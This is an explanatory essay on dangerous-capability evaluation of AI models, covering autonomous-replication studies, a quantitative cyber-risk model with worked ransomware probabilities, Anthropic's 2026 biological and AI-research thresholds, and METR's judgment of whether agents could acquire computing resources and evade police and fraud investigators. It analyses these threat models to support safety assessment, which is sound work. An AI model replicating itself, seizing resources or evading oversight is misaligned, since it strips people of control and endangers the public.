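Uuk and colleagues compared RepliBench with a study by Pan and colleagues, which used fewer but more integrated scenarios and found evidence that models could replicate themselves. Neither study demonstrated the full process. Because the two results conflicted, Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Researchers may never get much better evidence, because a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous.

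### Turning benchmark results into estimates of harm

Both uses of component tests end in a yes-or-no decision. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed estimating the expected harm instead. For cyberattacks, they calculate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Some risk assessors divide an attack into steps and use historical data to estimate the chance of success at each step for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose a benchmark for each step and rank its tasks by difficulty. Experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group is to develop malware with a model if a given task is the hardest one the model can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than nine times in ten. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, giving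 a best guess and a plausible range each time, and can revise their answers after discussing them.

This approach allows for human help from the start. Suppose a criminal group has a 50% chance of getting into a network, then a 20% chance of developing suitable malware, a 40% chance of spreading it and a 50% chance of collecting a ransom. Its chance of success is 2%. A model that raises the chance of developing the malware to 60% triples the group's chance of success to 6%, even if it could never collect a ransom by itself. An assessor who tested the model alone might have dismissed the risk because the model failed the last step. If the model also leads the group to attack twice as often, the expected number of successful attacks rises sixfold.

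Murray and colleagues define each probability as conditional on success at the earlier steps, so multiplying them doesn't require independence, but the experts must correctly adjust each estimate for that earlier success. A group that has already broken into a network is probably more skilled than the average group, so its estimated chance at the next step should be higher. The model can include attackers' skill as a separate factor that affects several steps.

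The calculation assumes that alternative routes succeed or fail independently. If an attacker can try two routes with a 30% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the two routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30%. Murray and colleagues also leave out routes that nobody has identified, which tends to make the estimate too low. They do not model the likely link between a higher chance of success and a larger number of attackers.

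The most serious dependence may come from the tests themselves. If evaluators failed to draw out a model's full ability, they may have underestimated it at every step. Suppose the tests imply a 20% chance at each of four steps, but there is a 10% chance that they were all too weak and the true figure is 60%. The overall chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.2⁴ + 0.1 × 0.6⁴,

or 1.4%. Averaging the two possibilities separately at each step gives 24%, and 0.24⁴ is only 0.3%. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included this uncertainty, it would outweigh every other factor in the model.

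The expert estimates take up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. The averages closely followed the trend in estimates from one of two groups of human experts. But on one scenario, the simulated experts gave a much lower estimate than the human experts of how useful a model with top marks on a capture-the-flag benchmark would be to attackers.

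There is no record of actual harm yet to check either set of estimates against. In one trial, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to an expert, who objected to all three. This shows that an expert can catch implausible numbers, but the other nine could still be wrong. Murray and colleagues suggest predicting the results of future experiments with human participants and comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

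### What developers infer in 2026

Developers still use the failure inference, but the part that the model must fail has become much larger. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

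The argument about CB-2 is that new weapons require rare expertise and the model cannot supply it. Anthropic has become less confident in the second premise. In June, it called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on demanding scientific scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. This exercise is closer to the whole task than a set of component tests, and it includes human help. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross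 the CB-2 threshold but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it.

Anthropic's decisions about automated AI research also concern a whole job. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, partly because the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Mowshowitz disputes a similar decision about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, though Mowshowitz considers it reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2.

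Since February 2026, Anthropic has also put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing risk overall, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR reasoned from unreliability on long tasks, rather than from a missing component, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026, barring a break in the trend. Agents at that level would still fail more than 20% of tasks that take people a day. METR judged such agents too unreliable to acquire computing resources and defend them against police and fraud investigators. It added that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its benchmark.

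That argument assumes replication would require high reliability. An agent that could make many attempts, and lose little when one failed, might succeed with lower reliability. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's statements, which METR did not independently verify, that OpenAI knew of no better way to draw out the model's abilities and had not suppressed them.

### The shortage of tests that set upper limits

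All these upper limits depend on tests that models still partly fail. METR checked how much room its tasks left by imagining an agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This imagined agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours with possibly faulty tasks excluded. METR's 13-hour projection fell between these figures, so its tasks might not have been able to measure a model at the projected limit. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 almost reached that limit, with a confidence interval that extended far above it.

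Other tests have reached the same point. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI had to limit how much text Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could process on its cyber challenges, because their success rates would otherwise have been too high to estimate time horizons reliably. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning models already score close to the maximum. When Mythos 5.1 scored in the range of concern on a saturated test of influence campaigns, Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

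Quantitative risk models have the same problem. Murray and colleagues use only benchmarks on which the best AI models score well below the maximum, because once a model solves the hardest task, the experts' answers no longer distinguish it from a more capable one.

Harder tests are expensive and slow to make. If 50 tasks each take 32 hours, timing two people on every task would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. By the time the tests were ready, new models might already pass them.

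Developers can use other kinds of evidence, but each has drawbacks. Experiments with human participants can take months. Surveys are quicker. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated research, the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no. Outsiders may reasonably want people with less stake in the answer to decide. Independent auditors could examine a company's internal evidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

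If a model could do the dangerous task, an accurate test would show that, and the developer would need a safety argument that did not depend on the model being unable to do it.
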